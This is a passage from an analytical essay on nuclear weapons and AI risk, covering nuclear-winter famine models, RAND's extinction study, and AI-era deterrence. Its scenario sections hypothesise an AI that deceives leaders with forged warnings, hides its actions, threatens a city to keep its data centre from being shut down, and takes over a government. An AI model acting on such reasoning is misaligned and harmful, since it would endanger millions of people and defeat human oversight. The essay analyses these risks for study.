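The National Academies did not choose between the groups. Their committee ran no models, did not link particular wars to particular outcomes and had no mandate to assess fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires at the start of the process and in human behaviour at the end, and it recommended that several teams run the same scenarios and compare results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee also wanted less attention to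 extreme cases. After the report came out, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still described scientists as divided.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly set up a panel that is now reviewing the same questions. Its report is due in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Pugwash, an organization of scientists who work on disarmament, quotes no findings yet in its account, *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026).

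### Warhead numbers, targets and thresholds

Harm grows more slowly than the number of warheads. In the table, going from 250 to 500 weapons of 100 kilotons raises the soot by about a quarter and the number of people without food by a fifth, presumably because the first weapons hit the most crowded places. By these figures, halving an arsenal would prevent much less than half the harm, which matters for any proposal to cap arsenals. With 250 weapons, raising the yield of each from 15 to 100 kilotons more than doubles both the soot and the number of people without food.

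Some scenarios use more warheads than states now own or deploy. By SIPRI's count, India and Pakistan together own about 360 warheads, so they could not fight the 500-weapon war, and a 250-weapon war would use about 70% of their warheads. The war among the major powers puts 4,400 warheads on cities, more than the 4,012 that all nine nuclear states now deploy, so it would have to draw on stored weapons. The largest scenario that the National Academies propose for future research uses 2,000 warheads, close to the 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. They consider it more plausible that a state at war would use about half its arsenal than all of it.

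The choice of targets may matter more than the number of warheads. A warhead that explodes over a city centre could start a firestorm, while the same warhead over a remote missile silo burns little. A war with 2,000 warheads aimed mostly at military sites could therefore send up less soot than one with 250 aimed at cities.

At the low end, damage can grow faster than the amount of soot. In a 2025 preprint, *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues used a Canadian climate model to simulate the effects of 12 to 24 Tg of soot. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 km and disappeared within a year. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg raised the amount that rose above that height from 2.0 to 5.2 Tg, because a thicker cloud absorbs more heat and rises higher. Cooling six to fifteen years after the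 war more than tripled, from 0.17 to 0.62 °C. In the 12 Tg runs, the world was slightly warmer during the first summer. The model represents the stratosphere only coarsely, so other teams need to check these results.

These models do not give a number of warheads below which the world would be safe from famine. Xia and colleagues expect mass food shortages in almost all countries once more than 5 Tg of soot reaches the stratosphere. But a limit stated in soot is of little use to a government, because a hundred small weapons might put 5 Tg into the stratosphere or almost none. Famine is less likely if fewer than about a hundred warheads are used, and less likely still if they hit few cities. The number of people who went hungry after a small war would depend largely on whether exporting countries kept selling food.

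Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled only a regional war, so their results do not show that a large war would be safe for everyone else. A rough calculation suggests that a sceptic about nuclear winter can still expect a famine after a large war. If 150 Tg of soot is what remains after rain removes 20%, the fires must have produced about 188 Tg. If only 6% of that reached the stratosphere, the total would be about 11 Tg, between the first two rows of the table. Several hundred million people might then go without food, compared with more than five billion in the last row. The calculation applies one group's percentage to another group's fires, so it supports only the general conclusion that a famine is possible, not these specific figures.

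### Catastrophe and extinction

None of these models comes close to showing human extinction. In the worst case in the table, about 1.4 billion people still have food after two years. Harvests would keep falling until the third or fourth year, but a tenth of the calories people ate in 2010 would still sustain about a billion people if the food reached them.

Survivors would also be unevenly spread. In most countries, fewer than a quarter of the population would live through the second year of the 150 Tg case. Australia would do much better, because its people eat mainly wheat and, in the model, its spring wheat yields hold up or even increase in the cooler weather. New Zealand would also fare better than most countries. Both would probably receive many refugees, and both might run short of fuel and fertilizer, which the model does not cover. Those problems could kill many people, but it is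 hard to see how they would kill everyone in both countries.

The case for extinction rests mainly on effects that nobody has modelled together. Johns Hopkins APL, a defence research laboratory, published a chapter arguing that assessments have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war, and that a complete assessment is out of reach for the foreseeable future. Hunger, radiation, ultraviolet light and disease could each make the others deadlier. The cold might also last longer than the soot, because snow and ice reflect sunlight. Some researchers think that a large enough war could start an ice age lasting a century or more. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in some scenarios with more soot, the temperature would fall further than it did in the last ice age. People survived that ice age, but it developed slowly and they did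 not depend on farms.

Some members of the UN panel have stronger views. Its deputy chair, Tomonaga, a survivor of the atomic bombings, hopes to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. The panel has not yet published its findings.

The models therefore support the overhang argument much better for catastrophe than for extinction. Even the model that predicts the least harm does not lower the estimate of tens or hundreds of millions of direct deaths. Extinction would probably require something else to kill the survivors. A misaligned AI that outlasted the war might do so, a possibility RAND considered in its study of AI and extinction.

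### The war that an AI might cause

All these studies assume a particular war and calculate its effects, so they don't show which war an AI would be likely to cause. If an AI deceived a president with a false warning, the president would probably pick from options that military planners had drawn up long before, and governments keep those plans secret. The National Academies could only recommend that experts work out a realistic mix of urban and other targets. The state under attack would choose its own targets in reply, and nobody knows whether it would spare cities.

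An AI with some influence over the targets might make the war more or less harmful than the models assume. If it needed power stations and data centres, it would have reason to steer the weapons away from cities. If it wanted to kill as many people as possible, it would steer them towards cities and might also choose the season. Xia and colleagues simulate wars that start on 15 May, early in the northern growing season, while Cheung and colleagues simulate wars that start on 1 January and find that some of the cooling arrives only after the first summer.

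Crop models also cannot predict whether societies would keep functioning. The famine figures are based on the assumption that each country would distribute its food to keep as many people alive as possible. That would require working transport, a government that people obeyed and a willingness to let some starve so that others could eat enough. The National Academies expect hoarding, panic and mass displacement, and warn that failures in finance, communications and supply chains could spread to countries far from the fighting. In a war that began with forged warnings or recordings, people might also distrust genuine announcements about where to find food.

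## Scenario studies: could an AI cause extinction or take control with nuclear weapons?

Climate models can estimate how many people would survive a nuclear war, but they assume the war happens. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at the American research organization RAND, examines whether an AI could kill every human being, including through nuclear war. It concludes that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors.

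Critics replied that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control of the world. If so, the arsenals might help an AI seize power even though they could not cause extinction. But an AI that depends on human industry would have a reason to avoid a nuclear war.

### How RAND tested for extinction

Vermeer described the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected this to hold because people are adaptable, numerous and spread across the planet. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. They assessed only whether an AI could kill every human, and set aside the collapse of society and the question of whether an AI would try.

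One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but a failure to find one might mean only that the team of three had not thought of it. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a scenario can be plausible and alarming without being conclusive. The study is therefore better evidence about the three dangers it examined than about AI in general. This limitation matters less for the overhang argument, which concerns weapons whose number and power are roughly known.

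The team found it harder to dismiss pathogens and climate change than nuclear war as causes of extinction. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause extinction, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as calling this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis. They added that it was unclear how AI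 would help cause it.

### The nuclear scenario

The researchers considered three of the four routes from AI to nuclear use: AI involvement in a government's launch decisions, deception of the people who make those decisions, and unauthorized control. The deception might be "soft", such as messages about an adversary that persuade leaders to strike, or "hard", such as manipulated technical data or signals. They associated unauthorized control with a future in which safeguards had weakened, and expected the AI to act through computer systems rather than by physical means.

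Each of the three could lead to a launch alone, though The Sociable writes as though all of them would have to happen together. The danger from AI in launch decisions depends on what governments choose to install, the danger of unauthorized control depends on how well they protect the systems they have, and the danger of deception depends mainly on whether people can still tell true information from false.

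AI Frontiers argues that governments will not delegate launch decisions, in part because a democratic leader who proposed this could expect to lose office. It cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". It considers authoritarian leaders still less willing to give up power, and cites China's "Chairman Responsibility System" as a command structure based on that reluctance. The polling is weak evidence, because governments set launch procedures in secret and seldom consult voters. Leaders' desire to keep control is better evidence, although a leader who feared dying in a surprise attack might still want a machine that could retaliate.

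Requiring a human decision may not be enough to prevent a launch caused by deception, because the deceived leader still makes the decision. NTI, a nuclear security organization, heard this concern in interviews with 32 experts, though it presents the interviews as a range of views, not a consensus.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent voice on AI safety, described a case of hard deception in September 2026. He told the news agency AFP that a future AI that saw people as obstacles could "convince people to initiate nuclear war, including by hacking into early warning systems". According to the AFP report, published by Prothom Alo as *Doomsday tech*, Russell stressed that such fears do not concern current systems, and he thinks human misuse of AI, such as a terror attack, is the greater risk over the next year or two. His statement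 is good evidence that an experienced researcher takes this route seriously, but it doesn't show how likely the hacking would be to succeed, since AFP quotes nothing from him on how an AI would get past the checks on a false warning.

The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction with nuclear weapons. "Constraints" could mean either the safeguards that prevent a launch or the physical limits on what the weapons can do. According to *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory's response to the full study, the researchers treat both deception and unauthorized control as serious risks. Their only reason for not calling these risks existential is that they think a single nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone.

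Vermeer's article supports this reading. He supposes that an AI has somehow gained the ability to launch all of the world's warheads, and he still expects survivors. RAND's conclusion about extinction would therefore hold even if every safeguard failed, so it offers little reassurance that today's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe short of extinction.

Vermeer gives three reasons to expect survivors. People are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach them all. Warheads aimed at the places with the most flammable material would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The meteor comparison is the weakest reason because it does not show how much ash people could survive. The worst case in the famine study by Xia and colleagues supports his conclusion more directly, because the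 number of people who would still have food is hundreds of thousands of times the number Vermeer thinks the species needs to survive.

Humanity could survive the war and still go extinct later. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the researchers warn that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, and that the risk of extinction could then be high even if enough people had survived to rebuild. This may explain why Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons to lower the risk of extinction, although he doubts that the weapons alone could cause it.

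### What an AI would need

The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would need extinction as an objective and control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching weapons or making chemicals. It would also have to persuade people to help it and hide its own actions long enough to succeed. Finally, it would have to keep working without people, because it would have to go on killing survivors after society began to collapse. Scientific American reports that Vermeer thinks an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

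A nuclear catastrophe requires far less than extinction does. An AI that tricked a president into launching would need to deceive people and get false information to them. It would not need to aim for extinction, control any missile or outlive the war. A faulty warning system could cause the same launch without any of the four capabilities. RAND's list can therefore offer reassurance only about extinction.

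An AI might also combine nuclear weapons with an engineered pathogen. The researchers suggest that the pathogen might not have to stay more than 99% lethal if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the places where people survived. Suppose a disease killed 99% of the world's eight billion people, leaving 80 million. The nuclear states have 9,745 usable warheads, so each warhead would have to kill about 8,200 survivors on average. That might be possible if the survivors had gathered in towns, but not if they had scattered to farms and islands. The officers and crews who carry out launches would also be dying of the disease, so the AI might have to bring about the launch before it knew where the survivors would be.

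Combined attacks complicate the substitution objection, which treats nuclear weapons and pathogens as alternatives. An AI that already had a dangerous pathogen could still gain from the arsenals if each weapon made up for the other's failures. This matters mainly for extinction, because if the pathogen alone could kill billions of people, the arsenals would add little to the probability of a catastrophe.

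### Is extinction the right test?

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND chose the wrong test. It considers the most important threat to be loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. Those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength, and disable enough of their opponents, to make resistance seem pointless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of its population.

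The same share of today's world population is about a million people. In the war that Xia and colleagues modelled with 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each, each explosion kills about half a million people on average, so two such weapons on crowded cities could match the Observatory's ratio. More than twelve thousand nuclear weapons exist. If a million deaths were enough to take over the world, the arsenals would be thousands of times larger than an AI needed.

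But the number of deaths does not determine whether a country surrenders. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, a share of the population several times larger, and Britain fought on. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country. Two nuclear explosions would not give an AI soldiers or police, and might unite governments against it. The Observatory suggests other ways an AI could get people to obey it, including manipulating their beliefs through the media and hiring workers with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. An AI that could do these things well enough might not need nuclear weapons.

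One reader of the Observatory's post objected that it "moves the goalpost", because RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction and had not tried to reassure anyone about nuclear war. The reader also denied that loss of control would make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. Someone defending the post replied that an AI with power over a population could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a pretext. The AI would not need to hurry, the defender argued, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it.

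RAND's narrow question was a reasonable one to ask, and the answer remains useful for understanding what nuclear weapons can do. But loss of control could be as permanent as extinction, and Ord counts lasting tyranny as an existential risk too, so a finding about extinction alone cannot settle how dangerous AI is. However, an AI that killed everyone after decades in power would probably depend little on today's arsenals, because it could have people build whatever weapons it wanted. Today's arsenals matter to the Observatory's scenario only if they help the AI take power.

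The Observatory also objects that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to three means, and that they were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are. Russell argues similarly in the AFP report that chimpanzees, if asked how humans could wipe them out, probably could not give all the right answers. A reader of the Observatory's post replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a concrete example of a strategy it could use. The Observatory admits that such scenarios are speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove them.

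The chimpanzee comparison makes AI seem more dangerous, but it also strengthens the substitution objection to the overhang argument. If a highly capable AI would have many methods that people cannot imagine, it would have less need of weapons that people already know about and protect.

### Nuclear threats as leverage

An AI might gain power by threatening to use nuclear weapons without using them. RAND's test would not cover this danger, because a successful threat kills nobody. A government would give in only if it believed that the AI could cause a nuclear explosion, that it would do so if refused, and that it would hold back if the government complied. It would be hard for the AI to convince a government of any of these.

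An AI that had secretly gained control of a few missiles could prove it by firing one, but the state under attack might blame another government and retaliate, starting the war that the AI meant only to threaten. A quieter demonstration, such as displaying launch codes that only a few officers should know, would be safer, but the officers would also learn from it where their defences had failed. They could then change the codes and disconnect equipment, and the AI might lose control of the missiles before the government had responded to its threat.

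An AI that relied on deception would have even less to threaten with, because making the threat would reveal the deception. If it said it could forge a convincing report of incoming missiles, officers would be suspicious of the next report, and the forgery would be less likely to work. The AI could instead threaten to trick a different nuclear state into attacking, but the threatened government could warn that state. An ability to deceive would therefore rarely give an AI much leverage. Revealing that ability could still do damage if it made officers distrust a genuine warning.

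Even a government that believed the AI could carry out its threat might doubt that it would. A threat to start a full nuclear war would be hard to believe if the war would destroy the AI too. A threat to destroy one city is more believable because the AI could expect to survive, provided the explosion did not set off a wider war. An AI could also make its threat more convincing by arranging for the attack to happen automatically unless it intervened, but a fault in that arrangement might start a war that neither the AI nor anyone else wanted.

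The AI's demand would matter as much as its threat. A government that gave up power permanently could not make the AI keep its side of the bargain, so it might prefer to resist while it still could. A small demand would be harder to refuse. Suppose that an AI asks a government to leave one data centre running for another month and threatens a city of a million people. If the government thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI can and will carry out the threat, refusing would lead to 100,000 expected deaths, assuming that everyone in the city would die. Complying might seem less harmful. After a month, however, the AI might be harder to remove, and it could make another demand.

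An AI could avoid most of these difficulties by gaining influence over a government that already had nuclear weapons. The leaders might follow its advice willingly, or a small group might seize power with its help. The Observatory mentions a takeover by an "AI-led team". Other states would then hesitate to bomb the AI's data centres, just as they hesitate to attack any nuclear power. Officers obeying what looked like a lawful government would still control the weapons, so the AI would not have to break into anything.

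In this version, the arsenal would protect a takeover that outsiders might otherwise reverse by force. This adds to the risk in a way that estimates of deaths from nuclear war and counts of survivors would not include. How much it adds depends on whether outsiders would have intervened against the same government if it had only conventional weapons. They might not have if the country were large and had a strong army.

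### Would an AI destroy what it depends on?

A large nuclear war would destroy much of the industry that AI systems need and kill many of the people who run it. The Sociable quotes the RAND researchers making a similar point about pathogens, that once a pandemic had killed enough people, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". According to this objection, an AI intelligent enough to start a nuclear war would usually see that the war would threaten its own operation, and so would avoid it.

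The chips might survive better than the systems around them. A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, cites estimates that a pulse at peak strength would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside tenfold, and he thinks large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. Power lines are more exposed. A data centre could therefore survive a war with working chips but no electricity, and would need people to restore the supply.

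Vermeer studied the electromagnetic pulse because a government might explode warheads in space as a last resort against a rogue AI. He found this option highly unattractive. Covering a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 detonations, with uncertain effects on the AI. The detonations would also cripple systems that people need, and other states could mistake them for a first strike.

How far an AI's dependence on industry would deter it depends on what it wants:

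| What the AI wants | Would dependence deter it from starting a large nuclear war? |
|---|---|
| To keep running, or to pursue a project for many years | Yes, for as long as it needs people and their industry |
| To complete a task or earn a high score within days | Only if the war would stop it from finishing |
| To prevent a shutdown or replacement that is about to happen | Weakly, because it would lose its future anyway |
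| To cause as many deaths as possible | No, unless it needed to survive to kill more |
| To win concessions through threats | It would avoid the war but might still risk one |

The objection is strongest for an AI with long-term plans, which is also the kind that many researchers fear most. Such an AI would want a world with working factories, at least until it could run them itself, so it would have reason to prevent a nuclear war and might even help governments avoid one. But if its developers were about to shut it down, it would be choosing between a ruined world in which it might survive and an intact one in which it certainly would not. A 5% chance that a backup copy would run again after the war could then seem better than no chance, unless the AI cared about what happened to the world without it.

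An AI with a short-term goal may have no reason to preserve next month's power supply. For example, an AI whose only goal was to win a simulated conflict, and that mistook a real command system for the simulation, would have no reason to avoid the destruction. The objection also does not cover errors, or a person who uses AI to start a war and accepts the likely result. RAND's fourth capability, continuing to operate without people, is necessary for extinction, but AI might cause a catastrophe in several ways that do not require it.

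The size and location of the war also matter. A war between India and Pakistan would leave data centres in North America and Europe standing. An AI running in them might expect to keep its electricity, and might even see an advantage in a crisis that distracted other governments. It would still risk the war spreading, or hunger and the collapse of trade interrupting its supply of new chips. But an AI's dependence on industry gives it less reason to avoid a regional war than a world war, and a regional war could still kill tens of millions of people.

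Progress in robotics would weaken the objection over time. The researchers thought an AI would need human help or generally capable robots to carry out an attack with pathogens. The Observatory replies that such robots may not be far off, and that an AI could meanwhile hire or persuade people to do the work. A reader of its post thought drones might already be able to spread a disease. But keeping power stations, mines and chip factories running after their workers have died would be much harder than spreading a disease, so an AI could acquire the means to attack long before it could safely do without people.

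Once machines could do all that work, a hostile AI would no longer need people, but it would still need the machines. A nuclear war would damage factories and power lines, whereas a pathogen would kill people and leave that infrastructure intact, so an AI that could choose freely between them would usually prefer the pathogen. Automation would make an attack on humanity more attractive to such an AI, but it would also make nuclear weapons a less likely method.

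## Deterrence theory: how AI could lead states to use their arsenals, and how arsenals could restrain states

A government could start a nuclear war because of AI even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted. It might fear that a rival's AI will find and destroy its missiles, or that the rival is about to build a system powerful enough to let it dictate terms to everyone else. These fears raise the added risk from today's arsenals. But the arsenals may also lower that risk by protecting a state that has fallen behind in AI, because even a rival with far better technology would have to fear retaliation. Deterrence theory, which studies how threats influence an opponent's choices, covers both effects.

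### How fear of a first strike leads to early use

China has spent decades building a second-strike capability against the United States. According to Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, many Chinese nuclear experts value mutual vulnerability, in which both states have this capability. They believe it makes both an arms race and nuclear use in a crisis less likely, benefits that strategists call arms race stability and crisis stability. A state may lose both benefits if it comes to believe that a rival's AI can locate its weapons.

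In peacetime, such a state has years to respond. It can build more missiles, hide them better, prepare to launch on warning, or give commanders advance authority to launch. It may do this without hostile intentions, but its rival sees a larger arsenal on higher alert and may respond with more sensors and interceptors, which would renew the first state's doubts.

In a crisis there is no time to build anything, and each government has to judge whether the other is about to attack. Let q be the probability it gives to that. If it waits and the attack comes, it loses L(wait) lives. If it attacks first, it loses L(first) lives to whatever weapons the rival has left. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nobody. A government that cared only about its own expected losses would therefore attack first when

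q > L(first) / L(wait)

When both states have a secure second strike, a state would lose almost as many people by attacking first as by being attacked first. The ratio of the first loss to the second is then close to 1, so a government would have to be almost certain that an attack was coming before striking first would reduce its expected losses. Suppose AI allows one state to destroy most of its rival's weapons by surprise, cutting its own losses from 100 million people to 30 million. Striking first would then reduce its expected losses if the chance of an attack was above 30%.

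The weaker state has little reason to attack first, since it cannot disarm its rival. But it knows that the stronger state has more to gain from a surprise attack, and it expects to have few weapons left if it waits to confirm a warning. It may therefore launch on weaker evidence than before. It might also drive its mobile missiles out of their garages and put the crews on alert. Even if both governments had acted only defensively until then, the stronger state could mistake these precautions for preparations to attack and raise its own estimate of q, perhaps from 10% to more than 30%.

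Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that fears of a first strike, even unjustified ones, could make states quick to attack.

Governments are more likely to misjudge AI than most military technologies. They can count planes and missiles, but AI has no comparable unit, and Rendall and colleagues consider existing assessments of its capabilities imprecise and often wrong. A cyberattack might also have crippled some of a state's forces before a confrontation began, without the state knowing. Two governments could then go to war, each believing it would probably win. Such overconfidence in an attacker would be as dangerous as fear in a defender. Nobody can rehearse destroying another country's whole arsenal, so a leader whose AI predicted a 99% chance of success could test the prediction only by starting the war.

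The inequality leaves out most of what holds leaders back. Few would accept 30 million certain deaths at home to avoid a somewhat greater expected number, especially while the crisis might still pass. These fears are therefore unlikely to lead to a deliberate first strike. A government that has put its forces on alert for fear of losing them could much more easily launch them on a false warning.

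### Could AI find and destroy every weapon?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that AI could undermine a second strike. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. If he is right, Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, the first state with such a system would soon be the only one with usable nuclear weapons, and could demand tribute from the others or annex their territory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raise a similar possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where better sensors expose submarines by making the oceans "transparent" and also reveal mobile launchers on land.

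In the Bulgarian-language analysis *Може ли изкуственият интелект да промени ядреното сдържане* ("Can artificial intelligence change nuclear deterrence"), Winter-Levy and Lalwani discuss three ways AI might help an attacker prevent retaliation. It might find the victim's weapons, disable the command networks through which the victim would order retaliation, or improve missile defences enough to stop the missiles that survived. They doubt any of these will be easy. Sensors may not detect a missile under a bridge, and a submarine's faint signals are hard to separate from the sea's background noise. Goldstein and Salib add that physics limits how far usable information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater.

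However intelligent an AI is, it cannot recover a signal that never reaches a sensor, but it could help engineers design more sensitive instruments, decide where to put them, and combine traces too weak for a human analyst to notice. The physical argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI could find submarines with today's equipment, but a weaker reason to doubt that a state could find them after spending years filling the sea with new sensors. The submarines' owner would probably notice that work and have time to respond.

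An attacker would also have to destroy hundreds of targets on land, in the air and at sea at almost the same moment. The table shows why this is so difficult, using invented numbers and assuming that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 3 | 5% |
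| 60 | 99% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 300 | 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 300 | 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

With a 99% success rate against each launcher, an attacker would have a 55% chance of destroying all the launchers in an arsenal of 60, but only a 5% chance in an arsenal of 300 (see table). The larger arsenal would almost always have something left to retaliate with, and if the survivor were a submarine, it could carry dozens of warheads. A state that fears AI therefore has reason to build more launchers. Small arsenals such as North Korea's would become vulnerable long before those of Russia or the United States.

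The assumption of independence matters because if all the launchers relied on one communications network, an attacker could stop them all at once by disabling it, without hacking the weapons. States can reduce this danger by keeping several independent communication channels, or by giving crews instructions in advance, as Britain does with the letters carried on its submarines.

A first strike need not destroy a whole arsenal if the attacker can shoot down the warheads that survive. If a strike destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 620 warheads, the size of China's, 31 would remain, and interceptors that stopped 80% of those would let about six through. If China fired all 620 first, interceptors with the same success rate would let 124 through. Missile defence therefore protects a state much better when that state strikes first, which is why a rival may find it threatening. Perry World House's *Emerging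 Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists the planned American system, Golden Dome, among the ways nuclear states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. Six warheads would still be a powerful deterrent. They would kill about three million people, at the half a million deaths per 100-kiloton weapon in the famine study by Xia and colleagues.

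Defenders would also adapt. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods of attack even if the attacker used superintelligence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that nuclear states have responded to each other's new technologies since the atomic age began. AI could also help defenders, for instance by planning less predictable patrols or designing better decoys. China's Rocket Force, which controls most of the country's nuclear missiles, is studying how AI could help its weapons get past defences, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026).

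Some countermeasures would make deterrence more secure but accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might spread launch authority more widely if it feared that AI-guided drones could assassinate the president. A state could install a "dead hand" that fired its weapons automatically unless officials sent a coded signal at regular intervals. A weak state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which missile defence could not prevent. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous. If states adopted them, a war could begin because somebody failed to send a signal, even if no AI had ever threatened their missiles.

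Judgments about the dispute depend largely on what kind of AI one imagines. Goldstein and Salib warn against assuming "godlike" systems that can do anything. Rendall and colleagues, like Russell in his chimpanzee analogy, doubt that people can predict what superintelligence could do. The sceptics have the better case about AI that improves existing sensors and speeds up planning, at least for large and varied arsenals. Nobody has evidence either way about a system that could invent new means of detection. Because governments have to plan their forces decades ahead, they may prepare for such a system anyway.

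### Chinese fears of American AI

Chinese military researchers have warned that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article recounts a New York Times investigation published on 23 November 2026 by Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, who reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former American officials. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said China worried that the United States could attack as soon as any weapon left its hiding place or began to move, according to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a report on the investigation in Taiwan's United Daily News.

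Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could shorten American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". The figure comes from a hypothetical scenario, not from current or planned American practice.

A faster decision would matter most against a moving target. Suppose a launcher travels at 40 km/h and a missile needs 15 minutes to reach the area. If the decision also takes 15 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 km of where a satellite saw it. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the radius shrinks to 11 km and the area to search falls by about 70%, to some 380 square kilometres. That is still a large area, so the attacker would also have to track the launcher while the missile was in flight. China's fear is therefore reasonable only if both decision speed and tracking improve.

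The researchers also worry about China's own use of AI. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that two Chinese military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. Philip Reiner, of the Institute for Security and Technology, told Buckley that nobody was handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI would now shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch.

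These accounts are evidence of fear, and La Nouvelle Tribune rightly cautions that they do not show that AI can find Chinese missiles. They include no official statement from Beijing, and military researchers everywhere have a professional interest in threats. But the concern predates the present wave of AI. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, cites a 2018 article in which Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University warned that conventional precision weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told the Times that China has to consider whether the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken its ability to retaliate. The example of the 620 warheads involves the same combination, in which each part makes the others more effective.

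China has also behaved somewhat as deterrence theory would predict. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the past decade China has fielded more types and greater numbers of nuclear weapons than ever before. In July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from the Center for Global Security Research at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, judges that China is probably adopting an "early warning counterstrike" posture, its version of launch on warning. China apparently still holds to its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but its leaders might consider breaking it if the country's existence were threatened. At a Senate hearing in December 2025, the former arms control envoy Marshall Billingslea also described China as moving to launch on warning (Lokmat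 Times, *US Senate sounds alarm on China's nuclear surge, AI war risks*, 2025).

The behaviour does not match the theory perfectly, because a state that wanted more influence would also build more missiles. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which published Zhao's report, says experts are divided over whether China is responding to military threats such as missile defence and precision weapons. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* notes that China has built hundreds of fixed silos, which are poorly suited to surviving a disarming strike. Its Chinese sources nonetheless consistently express a desire for more survivable forces. It also notes that Israel and Ukraine have recently used both precision and large numbers to attack expensive strategic forces, so China has reasons to worry that do not depend on superintelligence.

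If fear of American AI explains even part of China's nuclear expansion, arsenals and AI are already making each other more dangerous. That fear could also make China less willing to accept limits on an arsenal much smaller than the American or Russian one. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who has discussed these subjects with Chinese researchers, told the Times that talk of AI killing everyone remains abstract until someone names a mechanism. She thinks nuclear weapons are probably among the most likely mechanisms. Her remark is close to the overhang argument, but the mechanism she had been discussing with her Chinese counterparts starts with governments' fear.

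### Attacking a rival's AI programme

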